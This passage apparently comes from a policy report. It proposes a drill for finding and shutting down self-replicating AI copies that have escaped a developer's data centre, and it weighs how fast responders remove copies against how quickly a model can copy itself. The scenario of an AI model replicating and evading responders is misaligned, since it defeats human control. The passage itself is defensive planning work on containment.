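A drill for shutting down independent copies of an AI would need cloud companies, universities and volunteers in several countries to take part. Testers would install a harmless program on some of their machines that uses as much memory and electricity as a large model but cannot copy itself. Responders would have to find these programs and get the machines' owners to switch them off. In a second round, human experts would play the AI and move the programs between the participating machines while the responders searched. Smith and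 colleagues report that players in RAND's exercise wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and a way to coordinate with the companies involved, including foreign manufacturers. The drill would show whether such lists and contacts were good enough.

The second round would measure what share of the copies responders can remove each day. A separate test, in a sealed network with realistic defences, would measure how often a real model can set up a working copy of itself from start to finish. AISI's tests cover separate skills rather than the whole process, though AISI has named end-to-end tests as a direction for future research. If responders removed a fifth of the copies each day and the best models needed a month to make one, responders could expect to shut the AI down even after it had spread. If models needed only a day, each copy would on average produce another before responders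 found it, and stopping the AI would depend on catching it before it left the developer's data centre.
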